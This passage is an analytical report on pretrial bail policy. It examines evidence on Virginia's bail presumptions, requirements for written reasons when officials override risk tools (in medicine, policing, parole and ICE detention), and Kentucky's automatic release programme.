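In Virginia the charge triggered the presumption, not a score. From 1996 judges and magistrates had to presume that certain defendants should stay in jail. At first these were mainly people facing serious drug or violence charges who had similar earlier convictions. Legislators kept adding to the list until it covered more than 40 circumstances, including committing a felony while awaiting trial for another, according to *Impacts of Presumptions Against Bail* (BenYishay, 2023). Dunn's two minor thefts wouldn't have counted, but if both had been felonies he would have faced the presumption whether his risk was low or high.

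The burden of overcoming the presumption also fell on the defendant, rather than on the judge as in Kentucky. A defendant who could not show that he was neither dangerous nor likely to flee stayed in detention.

BenYishay, an economist at the College of William & Mary, studied 11,487 adults charged in October 2017. Courts released 50% of the 1,089 defendants who definitely faced a presumption, compared with 85% of those who faced none. (His summary gives 83% as the rate for "other defendants", but his table shows that this is the rate for all defendants.) After he adjusted for the type of charge, risk rating, locality and other factors, the rates were 60% and 84%. The gap was at least as wide among defendants with the lowest risk rating as among those with the highest.

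The presumption probably explains only part of the gap of 24 percentage points. He adjusted for 63 categories of charge, such as assault or larceny, and for whether the case involved a felony. But within those categories, legislators had applied the presumption to the offences they considered gravest, so judges would probably have held more of these defendants even without it.

Released defendants who had faced a presumption were no more likely than other released defendants to be rearrested before trial. The estimated difference was about zero, and the margins of error mostly ruled out a difference above 4 percentage points. Fewer than 5% of those who had faced a presumption received a new charge for a violent offence, nearly the same share as among the others.

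This suggests that courts could have safely released more people, although those who stayed in jail may have been more dangerous than the half who had persuaded a judge to release them. BenYishay replies that if judges had been picking out the safest defendants, a difference in arrests should have emerged once he adjusted for risk, and none did. However, all his factors together explain at most 12% of the variation in new arrests. He uses that figure to argue that charges are poor predictors, but it also means that judges could have been selecting on things his data don't contain, such as an employer willing to take the defendant back. He also counts new arrests but not missed court dates, although the presumption was about both.

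The work has a sponsor with a position on the issue. The version in BenYishay (2024), *Pretrial Justice in Virginia*, acknowledges a grant to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) from Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment. It also thanks the coalition behind the repeal campaign for comments on drafts. The data came from the state, and other researchers can check the figures. But NACDL goes further than the study can support when it states on its *Pretrial Justice in Virginia* web page that the presumptions "served only to increase rates of pretrial detention".

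### What the repeal changed

BenYishay's data come from almost four years before the repeal took effect on 1 July 2021, so they can only suggest what it would do. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Virginia Pretrial Data Project* (2024) evaluated the repeal itself, using difference-in-differences on about 157,000 defendants from 2020 to 2022 to compare those who met the old criteria for a presumption with those who didn't.

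The release rate rose from 65.4% to 66.8% for the affected group and fell from 92.7% to 91.8% for everyone else, a relative gain of 2.3 percentage points for the affected group. After weighting the two groups to make them more alike, the Sentencing Commission estimated the gain at 3.8 points. About 14,800 defendants met the old criteria in the 18 months after the repeal, so a 3.8-point gain means roughly 560 more people were released.

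The gain went to people with lower scores on the Public Safety Assessment's scale for new arrests:

| Score for new arrest | Change in release, affected group | Change in release, other defendants | Net change, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +4.6 | −0.9 | +5.5 |
| 2 | +5.1 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
| 3 | +2.8 | −1.8 | +4.6 |
| 4 | +2.6 | −2.1 | +4.7 |
| 5 | −2.6 | +0.1 | −2.7 |
| 6 | −4.8 | −4.2 | −0.6 |

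Analysts calculated these scores afterwards for research, so judges weren't following them. The pattern suggests that judges paid more attention to the defendant's record and other signs of risk once the charge no longer determined the starting point. The figures are unweighted, though, and some differences between neighbouring scores may be due to chance.

The evidence on safety is weaker. In the weighted analysis, new arrests rose by 1.5 percentage points and missed court dates by 1.1, but the commission calls both results marginal. Without the weighting, new arrests fell by 3.7 points in the affected group and by 3.0 points among other defendants, a slight relative improvement. Because the direction of the effect on arrests depends on the method, it doesn't firmly support either side of the argument.

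The repeal's estimated effect of 3.8 points is far smaller than the adjusted gap of 24 points in 2017. The charges probably explain much of that difference. Judges could still detain anyone they thought dangerous, and some may have kept to habits formed over 25 years. The "before" period also began in January 2020, so it included the first year of the pandemic, when release rates across the state were unusually high. Adding a variable for the pandemic left the commission's estimate unchanged, but the two groups were already so different that the pandemic may have affected them differently.

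The study also left out the 26% of defendants whose status under the old law was unclear, although including them in either group made no difference to the results. It had no criminal records from other states. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Virginia Pretrial Data Project* (2025) reports that about 30% of defendants charged in 2022 had an out-of-state record, so the earlier study probably placed some people in the wrong group. The special study in the 2025 report was about pretrial supervision and did not re-examine the repeal.

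A more basic problem is that the evaluation measured whether a court released the defendant at any point before trial, but not how long he waited. In BenYishay's data, defendants who faced a presumption and were eventually released had spent 13 more days in jail than other released defendants, after adjustment. If the repeal mainly shortened that wait, the evaluation would have missed most of its effect. Days in jail also determine how much money the repeal saved. BenYishay put the cost of the presumptions at $65.7 million a year by assuming that they added 58 days for each of 13,000 defendants, and nobody has checked that assumption against what happened after 2021. Measuring the change in jail time would help Virginia's legislators, who had debated bringing back some of the presumptions in each recent session, as BenYishay noted in 2024.

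## Requiring written reasons for an override

Kentucky's judges could override the presumption of release by saying two words, and most of them overrode it more often than they followed it. An obvious remedy is to require officials to write down their reasons. This could change their decisions, either because writing takes effort or because they fear blame, or it could add paperwork without changing their decisions.

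The best-designed studies of this question come from medicine and street policing, and they don't involve risk scores. Studies that do involve risk scores are more relevant, but their evidence is much weaker.

| Setting | What needs a written reason | Risk score? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotics, Boston and Los Angeles | Prescribing for an illness that antibiotics don't help | No | Randomised trial |
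| Police stops, New York City | Stopping someone on the street | No | Stops just before and just after an order |
| Bail, North Carolina | Requiring a secured bond | No, a checklist | Forms from after the reform only |
| Parole, New York | Denying parole despite low scores | Yes | A selection of denials |
| Parole, Michigan | Departing from the guidelines | In part | A change of rule that covers only recent offences |
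| Immigration detention | Releasing someone the tool said to detain | Yes | An audit of the reasons |

### Doctors who had to justify a prescription

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other respiratory infections that antibiotics can't cure. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three remedies in a randomised trial in 47 practices (*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*). In one, a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for such an infection got an on-screen prompt for a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the doctor typed nothing, "no justification given" appeared instead. Cancelling the prescription closed the prompt.

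Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices with the prompt. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices that got none of the interventions. The prompt therefore reduced inappropriate prescribing by about 7 percentage points (18 − 11), or one prescription in every 14 visits. Regular emails comparing doctors with the colleagues who prescribed least reduced it by about 5 points.

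Without the comparison group, the prompt would have appeared to account for all 18 points. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot of the same remedies, shows how misleading that could be. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, almost exactly as in the main trial, but none of the remedies had a significant effect on it. Every doctor in the pilot had taken a training module and knew that researchers were counting prescriptions, which may have been enough to cause the drop. The pilot was also too small to rule out a modest effect from the remedies.

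The effect of the prompts didn't last after researchers switched them off. *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine, 2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose over the next twelve months in practices that had used the interventions, while it kept falling in the comparison practices. The effect of the emails lasted longer. The investigators suggest that comparison with colleagues had made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves, whereas the justifications had depended on the prompt. Requiring written reasons for a year may therefore not create a lasting habit.

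Trials with children also support this. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials, finds that holding doctors accountable and giving them feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than communication training or stand-alone software did. But the review groups accountability with feedback, so it can't show the effect of either alone.

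### Police officers who had to hand in their notes

New York City's police made nearly 700,000 street stops in 2011. For each one, an officer filled in a form of check boxes and short fields. On 4 March 2013, lawyers suing the city over these stops asked a court to require officers to write down their reasons for each stop. The next day, the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their notebook entry on each stop and give the copy to a supervisor at the end of the shift.

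Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* compares stops just before and just after that day. It focuses on about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops. That share jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points on the day of the order, depending on the statistical model.

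The share rose because officers made fewer stops. Mummolo's estimates of the immediate drop range from 31 to 121 weapon stops a day, although the smallest could be due to chance. The number of stops that produced a weapon didn't detectably change. In a made-up example, officers make 300 stops a day and find 10 weapons, a success rate of 3.3%. If they skip the 100 least promising stops and still find 10 weapons, the rate rises to 5%.

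Officers dropped weak cases and kept strong ones, which is what a designer would want from requiring a written reason. Making fewer stops doesn't seem to have that effect alone. Weapon stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, probably because supervisors were demanding fewer, but the success rate had barely changed.

The order's details also help show whether officers were responding to the extra effort or to the risk of blame. Officers already had to record the details of each stop in their notebooks, though the lawyers suing the city argued that they often didn't. Under the order, a supervisor would now receive the page. Mummolo interviewed six officers, and several took the order as a sign of closer scrutiny. One remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." Six volunteers can't represent a force of over 30,000, and officers who had been neglecting their notebooks did face extra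 work. Still, the effect seems to have come more from officers knowing a supervisor would receive the page than from the work of writing it.

Officers could also avoid the new paperwork by not recording stops, which would make the success rate look better than it was. Mummolo checked for this by looking at uniformed officers, who would find it hardest to hide a stop because the person stopped could identify them. He found nearly the same effect among them. He also found no sign that officers had relabelled failed weapon stops as something else. The later figures are more doubtful. *Simulating Reform* (2026) cites official statistics showing that recorded stops had fallen below 10,000 by 2020, but its subtitle refers to the "persistence" of stop-and-frisk.

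Mummolo's findings are firm only for the days around the order. The success rate stayed high through 2015, but by then the city had lost the lawsuit and had a new mayor and police commissioner. Police also found fewer weapons in the following years, and he can't rule out that the order contributed. Homicides did not jump when the order took effect. There is no evidence that the order removed the racial gap in success rates.

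### Would the same thing happen with bail?

Doctors and police officers could avoid the paperwork by doing less. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic for a cold risks annoying the patient, and an officer who lets a pedestrian walk on usually risks nothing. A judge who releases Dunn may be blamed for his next offence, so the judge has a stronger incentive to detain him, which the requirement for a written reason must outweigh.

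In the earlier model, a judge who puts Dunn's risk at 12% expects to lose 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 by releasing him and 1.0 by setting money bail, so any override burden above 0.2 will make her release him. If she puts his risk at 30%, she expects to lose 3.0 by releasing him, and the burden would have to exceed 2.0 to change her decision. The burden of writing a sentence might be 0.2, but hardly 2.0. Requiring a written reason should therefore change the decisions she was nearly undecided about, much as police officers gave up only their least promising stops. Judges who feel strongly that moderate-risk defendants should post money bail will still write the sentence and set bail.

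### Bail forms in North Carolina

In North Carolina, a magistrate sets the first terms of release after an arrest. One option is a secured bond, which the defendant or a bondsman must back with money or property before release. State law already directed magistrates to avoid secured bonds unless they found a risk of flight, injury or interference with evidence, but these bonds were still the most common condition in Orange County, even for misdemeanours.

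The county introduced a checklist in October 2020, with a form for recording each decision. It had a statistical risk tool but lacked the staff to use it at this early stage. Under the checklist, the presumption for most lower-level misdemeanours is release without a secured bond, and magistrates use a short list of facts to screen other cases. On the form in the UNC School of Government's *Orange County Magistrates Desk Guide* (2021), magistrates must give written reasons for any secured bond, even one the checklist recommends. They must also explain any amount above a suggested maximum.

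*Pretrial Reform in Orange County, North Carolina* (Smith, Vaske and Hatton, 2022) examined 1,423 forms from the first 15 months. Magistrates required a secured bond in 29% of them, whereas money bonds had accounted for the majority of decisions before the reform. The earlier figure comes from other records because magistrates had not filled in such forms before. The change is large, but it is impossible to tell how much of it came from requiring written reasons, because the county introduced the presumption, the checklist, training for magistrates and the option of supervised release at the same time, during a pandemic.

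The overrides are more informative. Magistrates departed from the checklist in 221 cases, or 16%, and in 208 of these they were stricter than it recommended. The counts in the evaluation allow a rough calculation of how often they overrode each kind of recommendation:

| Checklist recommended | Cases | Overrides | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release on a promise, to someone's custody or on an unsecured bond | 1,117 | 208 | 19% |
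| Secured bond or supervised release | 306 | 13 | 4% |

When the checklist recommended a secured bond, the form required magistrates to explain their decision whether they followed the recommendation or released the defendant on easier terms. Both choices took about the same amount of writing, so the writing requirement can't explain why magistrates so rarely chose easier terms. They may have agreed with the checklist in these cases, which were the more serious ones, or they may have feared blame.

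Magistrates almost always wrote the required explanations. In a random sample of 825 forms, Smith and colleagues found only one that lacked an explanation for a secured bond, and about 25 that lacked the extra explanation for exceeding the suggested maximum. The most common omission, on 59 forms, was a box that duplicated information given elsewhere. In the early months, staff at the university's Criminal Justice Innovation Lab, which Smith directs, read every form and gave feedback to the chief magistrate. The UNC School of Government similarly advises other districts to check every form in the first weeks, then taper down to spot checks. The high completion rate shows that officials will complete a form that somebody reads, but not that the explanations were good, because the evaluators checked only whether the lines were filled in.

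Because the forms record facts about each case, the evaluators could also test whether those facts accounted for racial differences in the use of secured bonds. Black defendants got secured bonds in 35% of cases and white defendants in 24%, and a gap remained after the evaluators adjusted for those facts. Preliminary evidence suggested that the gap had been wider before the reform.

A similar form had less impressive results in Judicial District 2, five rural counties in the east of the state, where the committee considered a statistical risk tool but chose a checklist. *Bail Reform in North Carolina Judicial District 2* (Smith and Vaske, 2021) reports that magistrates departed from the checklist's recommendations on 25% of 1,859 forms. They required secured bonds in 36% of cases at the lowest level of misdemeanour, despite a presumption against such bonds. State law can require a secured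 bond after a missed court date, and the figure was 25% when cases that magistrates had marked as compulsory were excluded.

One magistrate set a $20,000 bond for misdemeanour possession of marijuana, although the district's table suggested a maximum of $500 for Class 2 misdemeanours, the second-lowest level. The magistrate wrote that the defendant had an "extensive criminal history including drug and assault offenses". Having to write a reason specific to the defendant did not limit the amount.

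The comparison between the two places also suggests that a policy can change decisions without requiring reasons. In District 2, magistrates who didn't require a secured bond mostly used an unsecured one, under which the defendant owes money only if he misses court. They used unsecured bonds on 41% of all forms and written promises to appear on 3%. In Orange County, magistrates used unsecured bonds on 0.3% of forms and written promises on 63%. Orange County's policy states a preference for written promises, and a note on the form repeats it. Magistrates in the two areas may have had different habits beforehand, but a sentence of guidance takes less effort than a written explanation and may have had more effect here.

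The effect on jail is unclear in both places. Average monthly bookings fell by 28% in Orange County and 34% in District 2, but the pandemic reduced arrests, and Orange County's prosecutors and police were also bringing fewer misdemeanour charges. The length of stays hardly changed, except that the share lasting 4 to 30 days fell slightly in Orange County.

### New York's parole board and its low-risk prisoners

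New York's parole board uses a risk score from a tool called COMPAS, and since 2017 it has had to explain any denial that departs from the score.

The release rate averaged 20% from 2012 to 2015 and rose to 31% in 2017, according to *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022). By 2019 it was 40%, according to *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021), though the two sources may count different groups of prisoners. This rise is weak evidence that requiring written reasons changed decisions. New commissioners joined the board in 2017, and they may have released more people than their predecessors under any rule. Part of 2017 also came before the regulation took effect.

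The board could have released more low-risk people. Laqueur and Copus built their own prediction model from 91 facts about each prisoner and his case. They estimate that from 2012 to 2015 the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the share of released prisoners whom police rearrested. The estimate holds even if the prisoners the board turned down were twice as dangerous as the model predicted. Since 2011 the legislature had required the board to give more weight to rehabilitation and risk, but it hadn't yet required the board to explain decisions that departed from a risk score.

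Heller and colleagues at the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy organisation, read 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in denial. In 85% of them, the prisoner had a low risk score for violence and arrest. The commissioners gave the original crime as their only reason in 60% of cases, combined it with concern about public safety in 30%, and relied on public safety alone in 10%.

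The commissioners mostly obeyed the regulation. They acknowledged the low scores, stated that they were departing from them, and gave a reason. One panel wrote that "these factors must be weighed against the magnitude of your crime". That reason would fit almost any prisoner with a serious conviction, and because the prisoner can't change what he did, the board can use it to deny him at every hearing. Another panel told a prisoner that he came across as "having an inflated opinion of yourself", which is more personal but has little to do with any scale in the assessment.

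These transcripts don't prove that the regulation failed. A support group for prisoners supplied them, and they cover only 122 people, all serving life sentences, whose original crimes were bound to matter a great deal to the commissioners. They also include only denials, so they would leave out anyone released because commissioners couldn't think of a good reason to refuse. A better test would compare how often commissioners who served both before and after the regulation denied prisoners with low scores in each period.

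The transcripts also confirm the weakness in the regulation's wording, which lets the board accept a low score and still refuse parole because of the crime. Requiring a commissioner to explain her decision makes that choice visible, which has some value, but gives her no reason to decide differently.

Appeals put little pressure on the board to reason better. Heller and colleagues report that appeals overturn only about 11% of denials, often because the board failed to mention a factor that the law required it to consider. The prisoner then gets another interview, not parole. A board that wants to avoid losing appeals gains more from mentioning every factor than from explaining any of them well, which encourages it to use standard paragraphs.

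### Michigan's closed list

For years before 2018, Michigan had required "substantial and compelling" written reasons for departing from its parole guidelines. Legislators then restricted the board to eleven listed grounds for denying parole to high-scoring prisoners, evidently because they thought the open-ended rule had left it too free. That was a political judgement, not a measurement, but they had seen a written-reasons rule in practice. Heller and colleagues cite the Michigan law as an example for New York to follow.

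A simple comparison of how often the board denied high-scoring prisoners before and after the change would be misleading. The list applies only to offences committed since December 2018, so the first prisoners it covered had short minimum sentences and had usually committed less serious crimes. The board would probably have denied fewer of them under the old rule too.

A much better comparison is between two prisoners with the same high score who come before the same board in the same month, one for a robbery in November 2018 and the other for a robbery in January 2019. The board must use the closed list only for the second prisoner. A lower denial rate among prisoners like the second would be good evidence that the list restrains the board. The comparison would fail if the board applied the list to everyone for simplicity, because the two groups would then have similar denial rates even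 if the list had changed many decisions.

The state's yearly counts of denials by ground should also show whether the board is evading the list of permitted grounds. If denials for an inadequate release plan, one of the broadest grounds, rise while denials on narrower grounds fall, the board may be choosing the ground after it has made the decision.

### Immigration officers who left the reason out

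Officers at ICE, the immigration agency, must also give reasons when they depart from their risk tool's recommendation. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published an audit of these reasons in June 2024. According to HSToday, a news site about homeland security, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 3.5%. The auditors examined a statistical sample of 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them, or 71%. If the sample is representative, about 8,400 releases lacked an adequate reason. NTD's *Federal Watchdog Outlines Raft of Problems With Immigration Enforcement* reports that in one such case the officer wrote only that the person was being released.

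The auditors blamed a lack of oversight. The office that used to oversee the risk assessments had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had not given the job to anyone else. A supervisor still had to approve each release and presumably saw the form, but approval evidently didn't depend on what the officer had written. ICE agreed to write a formal policy and to put an office in charge. The inspector general later closed the recommendation about the policy but left the one about the office open.

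So overrides were rare even though ICE hardly enforced the requirement to justify them, which makes it hard to credit the requirement with keeping them rare. In practice an officer could satisfy it with a few empty words, which took about as much effort as a Kentucky judge needs to say "flight risk". Yet Kentucky's median judge overrode most recommendations to release, while ICE overrode only 3.5% of recommendations to detain. The difference must come mainly from something else, such as the default of detention, the need for a supervisor's approval, or officers' agreement with the tool.

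The requirement could still have discouraged some overrides if officers thought an inspector might read their reasons after a crime, even if nobody read them at the time. But officers with that worry who did release people would probably have protected themselves with a careful explanation, and 71% of the sampled records had no adequate one.

The figure of 3.5% may also be too low, because an officer can avoid overriding the tool by not running it. ICE skipped the assessment for 43% of the people it detained in 2022 and 33% in 2023. The Newark and New York offices completed all their assessments, while Houston completed 31% and Denver 25%. Officers in Houston told the auditors that each office could "do things their way". The count of overrides leaves out anyone ICE releases without an assessment. Strict rules about reasons could make this worse, since an officer who wants to release someone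 would have a motive to skip the assessment and avoid having to give a reason.

A release can be right even if the officer's written reason for it is poor. ICE processed about 273,000 people in 2023 and had funding for an average of 25,000 detention beds a day, so officers may have released some people because there was nowhere to hold them. If so, the truthful reason was "no bed", and Congress could have learned from it that the tool recommended detention regardless of the space available.

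The inspector general's audit also checked only the reasons for releasing people against the tool's advice. About 99% of those released had a high rating for flight risk. Nobody had to explain why ICE detained any of the others. When an agency audits only lenient overrides, its staff learn that nobody will question a decision to detain.

### Signs of an empty requirement

Stock phrases are the easiest sign that a written reason contains little about the case. If a judge writes "flight risk" about a defendant, the phrase would also fit half of her other defendants. "Missed court last year and nobody at the address he gave knows him" is specific to him, and his lawyer can answer it by finding someone there who does. An agency can test reasons in bulk by removing the names, showing a reader each reason with two case files, and asking which file it came from. If the reader is right only about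 half the time, the reasons contain almost nothing specific to the cases.

That test doesn't work for a closed list, because officials are supposed to use the same words. The agency should instead look at how the choices are distributed, for instance by reordering the list for half of its staff. If the first ground listed is the most popular in both versions, officials are ticking a box to get past the form. Passing these tests isn't enough, because even a specific reason can accompany a bad decision, as the $20,000 bond shows.

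One way to find out whether anyone reads the reasons is to ask who read last month's and what they did about them. Orange County could have answered this in late 2020, but ICE probably couldn't have answered it at any time after January 2017. A supervisor's signature is weak evidence that she read the reasons, because she may sign everything. An agency can check by having a few officers submit training cases with irrelevant reasons and counting how many are sent back. It should repeat the check every year, since officials will eventually notice if nobody is reading the reasons.

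The last thing to check is whether a bad or missing reason has any consequence. The agency should count how many reasons a reviewer rejected and how many decisions changed as a result. If none of several thousand reasons were rejected, either every reason was good or nobody had the power to reject one. The consequence needn't be severe or take much staff time. In the antibiotics trial, when a doctor gave no justification, the software recorded that where colleagues could see it. A court could similarly print "no reason given" on the bail order that goes to Dunn and his lawyer, who could then show it to the next judge.

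## Releasing people without a reviewer: Kentucky's automatic programme

Requiring officials to give reasons makes overrides harder but still allows them. Kentucky has removed the judge's override in about a fifth of its criminal cases. An officer from Pretrial Services checks the arrest, the charges and the risk score, and if all three qualify, the defendant goes home without anyone calling a judge. The 2011 presumption of release already covered most of these defendants, so the programme shows how much judges' power to override it had limited releases.

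### Who qualifies

The state called the programme Administrative Release, and a few counties piloted it from September 2013. According to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*, each judge could choose from November 2015 whether to use it, and it became mandatory statewide on 1 January 2017. About 80 of the 120 counties joined during 2016, and the last 17 joined only once it was required.

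These dates and most of the evidence come from Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, a companion to her study of the 2011 law. Under the January 2017 rules, a case had to pass three tests:

1. The arrest had to be a fresh one, so a warrant for missing court or an indictment didn't count.
2. Every charge had to be on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance.
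3. The defendant's two Public Safety Assessment scores had to add up to less than 8, on a scale from 2 to 12.

The list of charges excluded far more cases than the score did. Qualifying charges were present in 34% of cases, while 75% had a low enough score. Overall, 21% passed all three tests.

Dunn's minor theft charge could have qualified him for automatic release, but his two scores add up to 8, just above the limit. The officer would have called a judge, who could have set bail at $1,000 as before. If Dunn had attended his hearing last year, his total would have been low enough for him to go home.

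Officials can still keep an eligible person in jail, but it takes some effort. Since December 2016, an officer who thinks a judge should see an eligible defendant has been able to ask the head of Pretrial Services, or a deputy, for approval to stop the release. This reverses the rule in immigration detention, where an officer needs a supervisor's approval to release someone. Judges can also take a case out of the programme by writing a bail amount on the arrest warrant. The court data don't record this, so nobody knows how often it happens.

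### What changed

Albright compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones in the same county, from six quarters before the programme began there to three quarters after. She excluded 21 counties that had started early under their own rules, leaving 99 counties and about 137,000 cases. This evidence is firmer than that in her study of the 2011 law because it covers 18 months before the change instead of 82 days, and release on recognizance moved in parallel in the two groups throughout those months.

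She also checked whether people had worked around the programme. Police didn't start choosing different charges, officers didn't adjust scores around the cut-off, and the number of arrests didn't change. Judges didn't become harsher with the defendants they still saw, which matters because those defendants are her comparison group.

Her main outcome is release on recognizance, under which the defendant promises to return and owes nothing if he doesn't. She counts it separately from unsecured bail, under which he may owe money if he fails to return.

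| Outcome for eligible defendants | Before | Effect of the programme, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 |
| Unsecured bail | About 47% | About −30 |
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 |
| Out of jail within a day | 76.6% | +13.7 |
| Missed a court date | 10.7% | +3.3 |
| Rearrested before trial | 8.4% | +0.7 (not statistically significant) |

The programme should have raised release on recognizance to 100% for eligible defendants. The measured rate fell short mainly because Albright had to infer eligibility from charges and scores, and sometimes got it wrong. In the counties that joined in January 2017, when the procedures had settled, the rate rose from 20% to 90%.

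The 20.6-point fall in money bail is the figure to compare with the 15 points she found for the 2011 recommendation, and it looks only a little bigger. The 2011 figure counts unsecured bail as non-financial release, so comparing it with the 50 points would wrongly suggest that a binding rule is more than three times as strong.

The automatic programme had much less money bail to remove than the 2011 recommendation did. Judges had required money from a third of the eligible group, and the programme ended 63% of those requirements. In 2011, about 69% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants faced money bail, and the recommendation ended roughly 22% of it (15 ÷ 69). The two groups differ because the automatic programme covers only minor charges, and judges might have followed a recommendation more readily for shoplifters than for burglars. Even so, five years after the legislature made release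 the presumption, judges were still requiring money from a third of the people with the mildest charges and low scores.

The programme also got more people out of jail, whereas the 2011 law had only a weak effect on this. Before the programme, 88.6% of eligible defendants left jail at some point before their case ended. The programme raised that share by 6 points, so about half of those who would have stayed in jail until their case ended were released.

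### How many days in jail it saved

Albright reports that hours spent in jail fell by 42% or 43%, depending on the passage. From this she calculates that the programme reduced time in jail by 223,000 hours a year, or about 9,300 days, which is 26 days for each additional missed court date.

The percentage is more reliable than the number of days. She estimated the percentage on a nearly logarithmic scale, which in effect averages the percentage changes in people's stays. Suppose one defendant's stay falls from 10 hours to 4 while another's remains at 200. On that scale, detention falls by more than a third, but the total falls only 3%, from 210 hours to 204. She got the number of days by applying the percentage to the total, which is right only if long stays shrank in the same proportion as short ones. They may have, since some people who would have stayed for weeks went home, but the published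 estimates don't show whether they did.

This affects whether the programme saved money. Albright values 9,187 days of jail at about $36 each, or $330,000 a year, and 385 additional missed court dates at $560 each, or $216,000. (Elsewhere she puts the missed dates at 360 or 364.) The saving would disappear if the true number of days were below about 6,000. But $560 may be too high for a minor case, and the calculation leaves out the value of those days to the people who would have spent them in jail.

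### Losing the bail and losing the wait

The programme ended money bail for some people and let everyone eligible leave without waiting for a judge. Albright separated the two effects by comparing counties where judges had mostly set money bail for minor charges with counties where they had mostly set unsecured bail. Defendants with unsecured bail never had to pay to leave, so if the programme got them out faster, the reason must be that they no longer had to wait for a judge.

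Her preferred method uses these differences across all 99 counties and assumes that each change has the same effect everywhere. It gives the following results for every 100 people whom the programme moved to release on recognizance:

| Outcome | Moved from money bail | Moved from unsecured bail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additional people out within a day | 47 | 12 |
| Additional people who missed court | 12 | 4 (could be chance) |
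| Additional people rearrested | 5 (borderline) | 0 |

The first column combines the effects of both changes, since people who no longer had money bail also skipped the judge. Her detailed estimates imply that if a judge had replaced money bail with unsecured bail, 35 more of every 100 people would have been out within a day, and that skipping the judge accounts for the other 12.

These figures allow a rough breakdown of the whole effect, though her paper doesn't give one. Of every 100 eligible defendants, about 21 no longer had to find money, which led to about 7 more releases within a day (21 × 0.35). About 50 no longer had to wait for a judge to set bail, which led to about 6 more (50 × 0.12). The total of about 13 is close to the 13.7 she measured. By this estimate, nearly half of the gain came from skipping the wait.

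That half may be a smaller benefit than it appears. Judges had 24 hours to set bail, so a defendant who leaves after 20 hours instead of 25 counts as a success on this measure, just like one who would otherwise have stayed for a week. A designer who can't take decisions away from judges could get some of the same benefit by requiring them to decide sooner.

The increase in missed court dates came mostly from ending money bail. A person in jail can't miss court, so releasing more people causes some of the increase automatically. Using the raw 5-point rise in missed dates, Albright calculates that the newly released would have to miss court about 70% of the time to explain the whole increase. With her main estimates of 3.3 more missed dates and 6 more people released, the figure is 55%, which is still implausibly high for people arrested for minor offences. Money bail therefore probably persuaded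 some people to come to court, whereas the threat of a later bill did little, perhaps because courts seldom collect.

The change in rearrests was not statistically significant, but the programme may still have increased them. The margin of error for the whole programme runs from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. The estimated rise of 5 in 100 among people who no longer faced money bail would mean a rise of about 1 point across the eligible group, which is well within that range.

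### Asking judges, as Philadelphia did

Philadelphia tried to reduce money bail for similar defendants without limiting anyone's discretion. In February 2018 the new district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that his office would stop asking for money bail when the main charge was one of 25 offences. The list covered nearly two-thirds of the city's cases and included some felonies. Bail magistrates, who don't work for the district attorney, could still set any bail they chose after a hearing of a minute or two.

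*Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (Ouss and Stevenson, 2022) compared eligible with ineligible defendants before and after the announcement. Release on recognizance rose by 11 percentage points, or 22%, but the share of defendants in jail before trial didn't change. Most of those who benefited would otherwise have paid a deposit of $500 or less, or agreed to supervision or unsecured bail. The large bail amounts that keep people in jail stayed the same. The Appeal's *Study Measures Impact of Larry Krasner's New Bail Policy in Philadelphia* cites a newspaper report that magistrates were still setting bail in most of the felony cases on the list.

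An 11-point change is substantial for a policy that altered only what the district attorney's representative asked for at the hearing, without legislation and without making overrides harder. But the magistrates chose which defendants to treat more leniently, and they mostly chose people who would have been released anyway. The same thing happened in Kentucky after 2011. By Albright's comparison, Philadelphia's policy removed about 15% of the money bail that eligible defendants faced, while Kentucky's automatic programme removed 63%.

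The two studies also reach different conclusions about whether money bail gets people to court. Ouss and Stevenson found that dropping it made no difference to missed court dates or new crime, and they could rule out even small increases. Albright found 12 more missed dates for every 100 people whose bail was dropped. One explanation is that magistrates dropped bail where it had no effect on attendance, while Kentucky's rule dropped it for everyone eligible, including people whose attendance depended on it. However, Ouss and Stevenson found no harm even among magistrates who were already lenient and should have had fewer safe cases left. Another difference is that Philadelphia's policy released nobody who would otherwise have been in jail, so it couldn't add missed court dates by freeing more people.

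If the first explanation is right, a pilot that leaves officials free to override will make a reform look weaker and safer than a binding version would be. A legislature that sees no rise in missed court dates under a voluntary scheme should still expect some rise if it makes the scheme compulsory.

### A different binding rule in Illinois

In 2023 Illinois became the first state to end money bail. Campaigners for the change had concluded from earlier reforms that leaving the decision to judges didn't work. Albright quotes an account that describes the law as creating "bright-line rules" that take tools away from judges.

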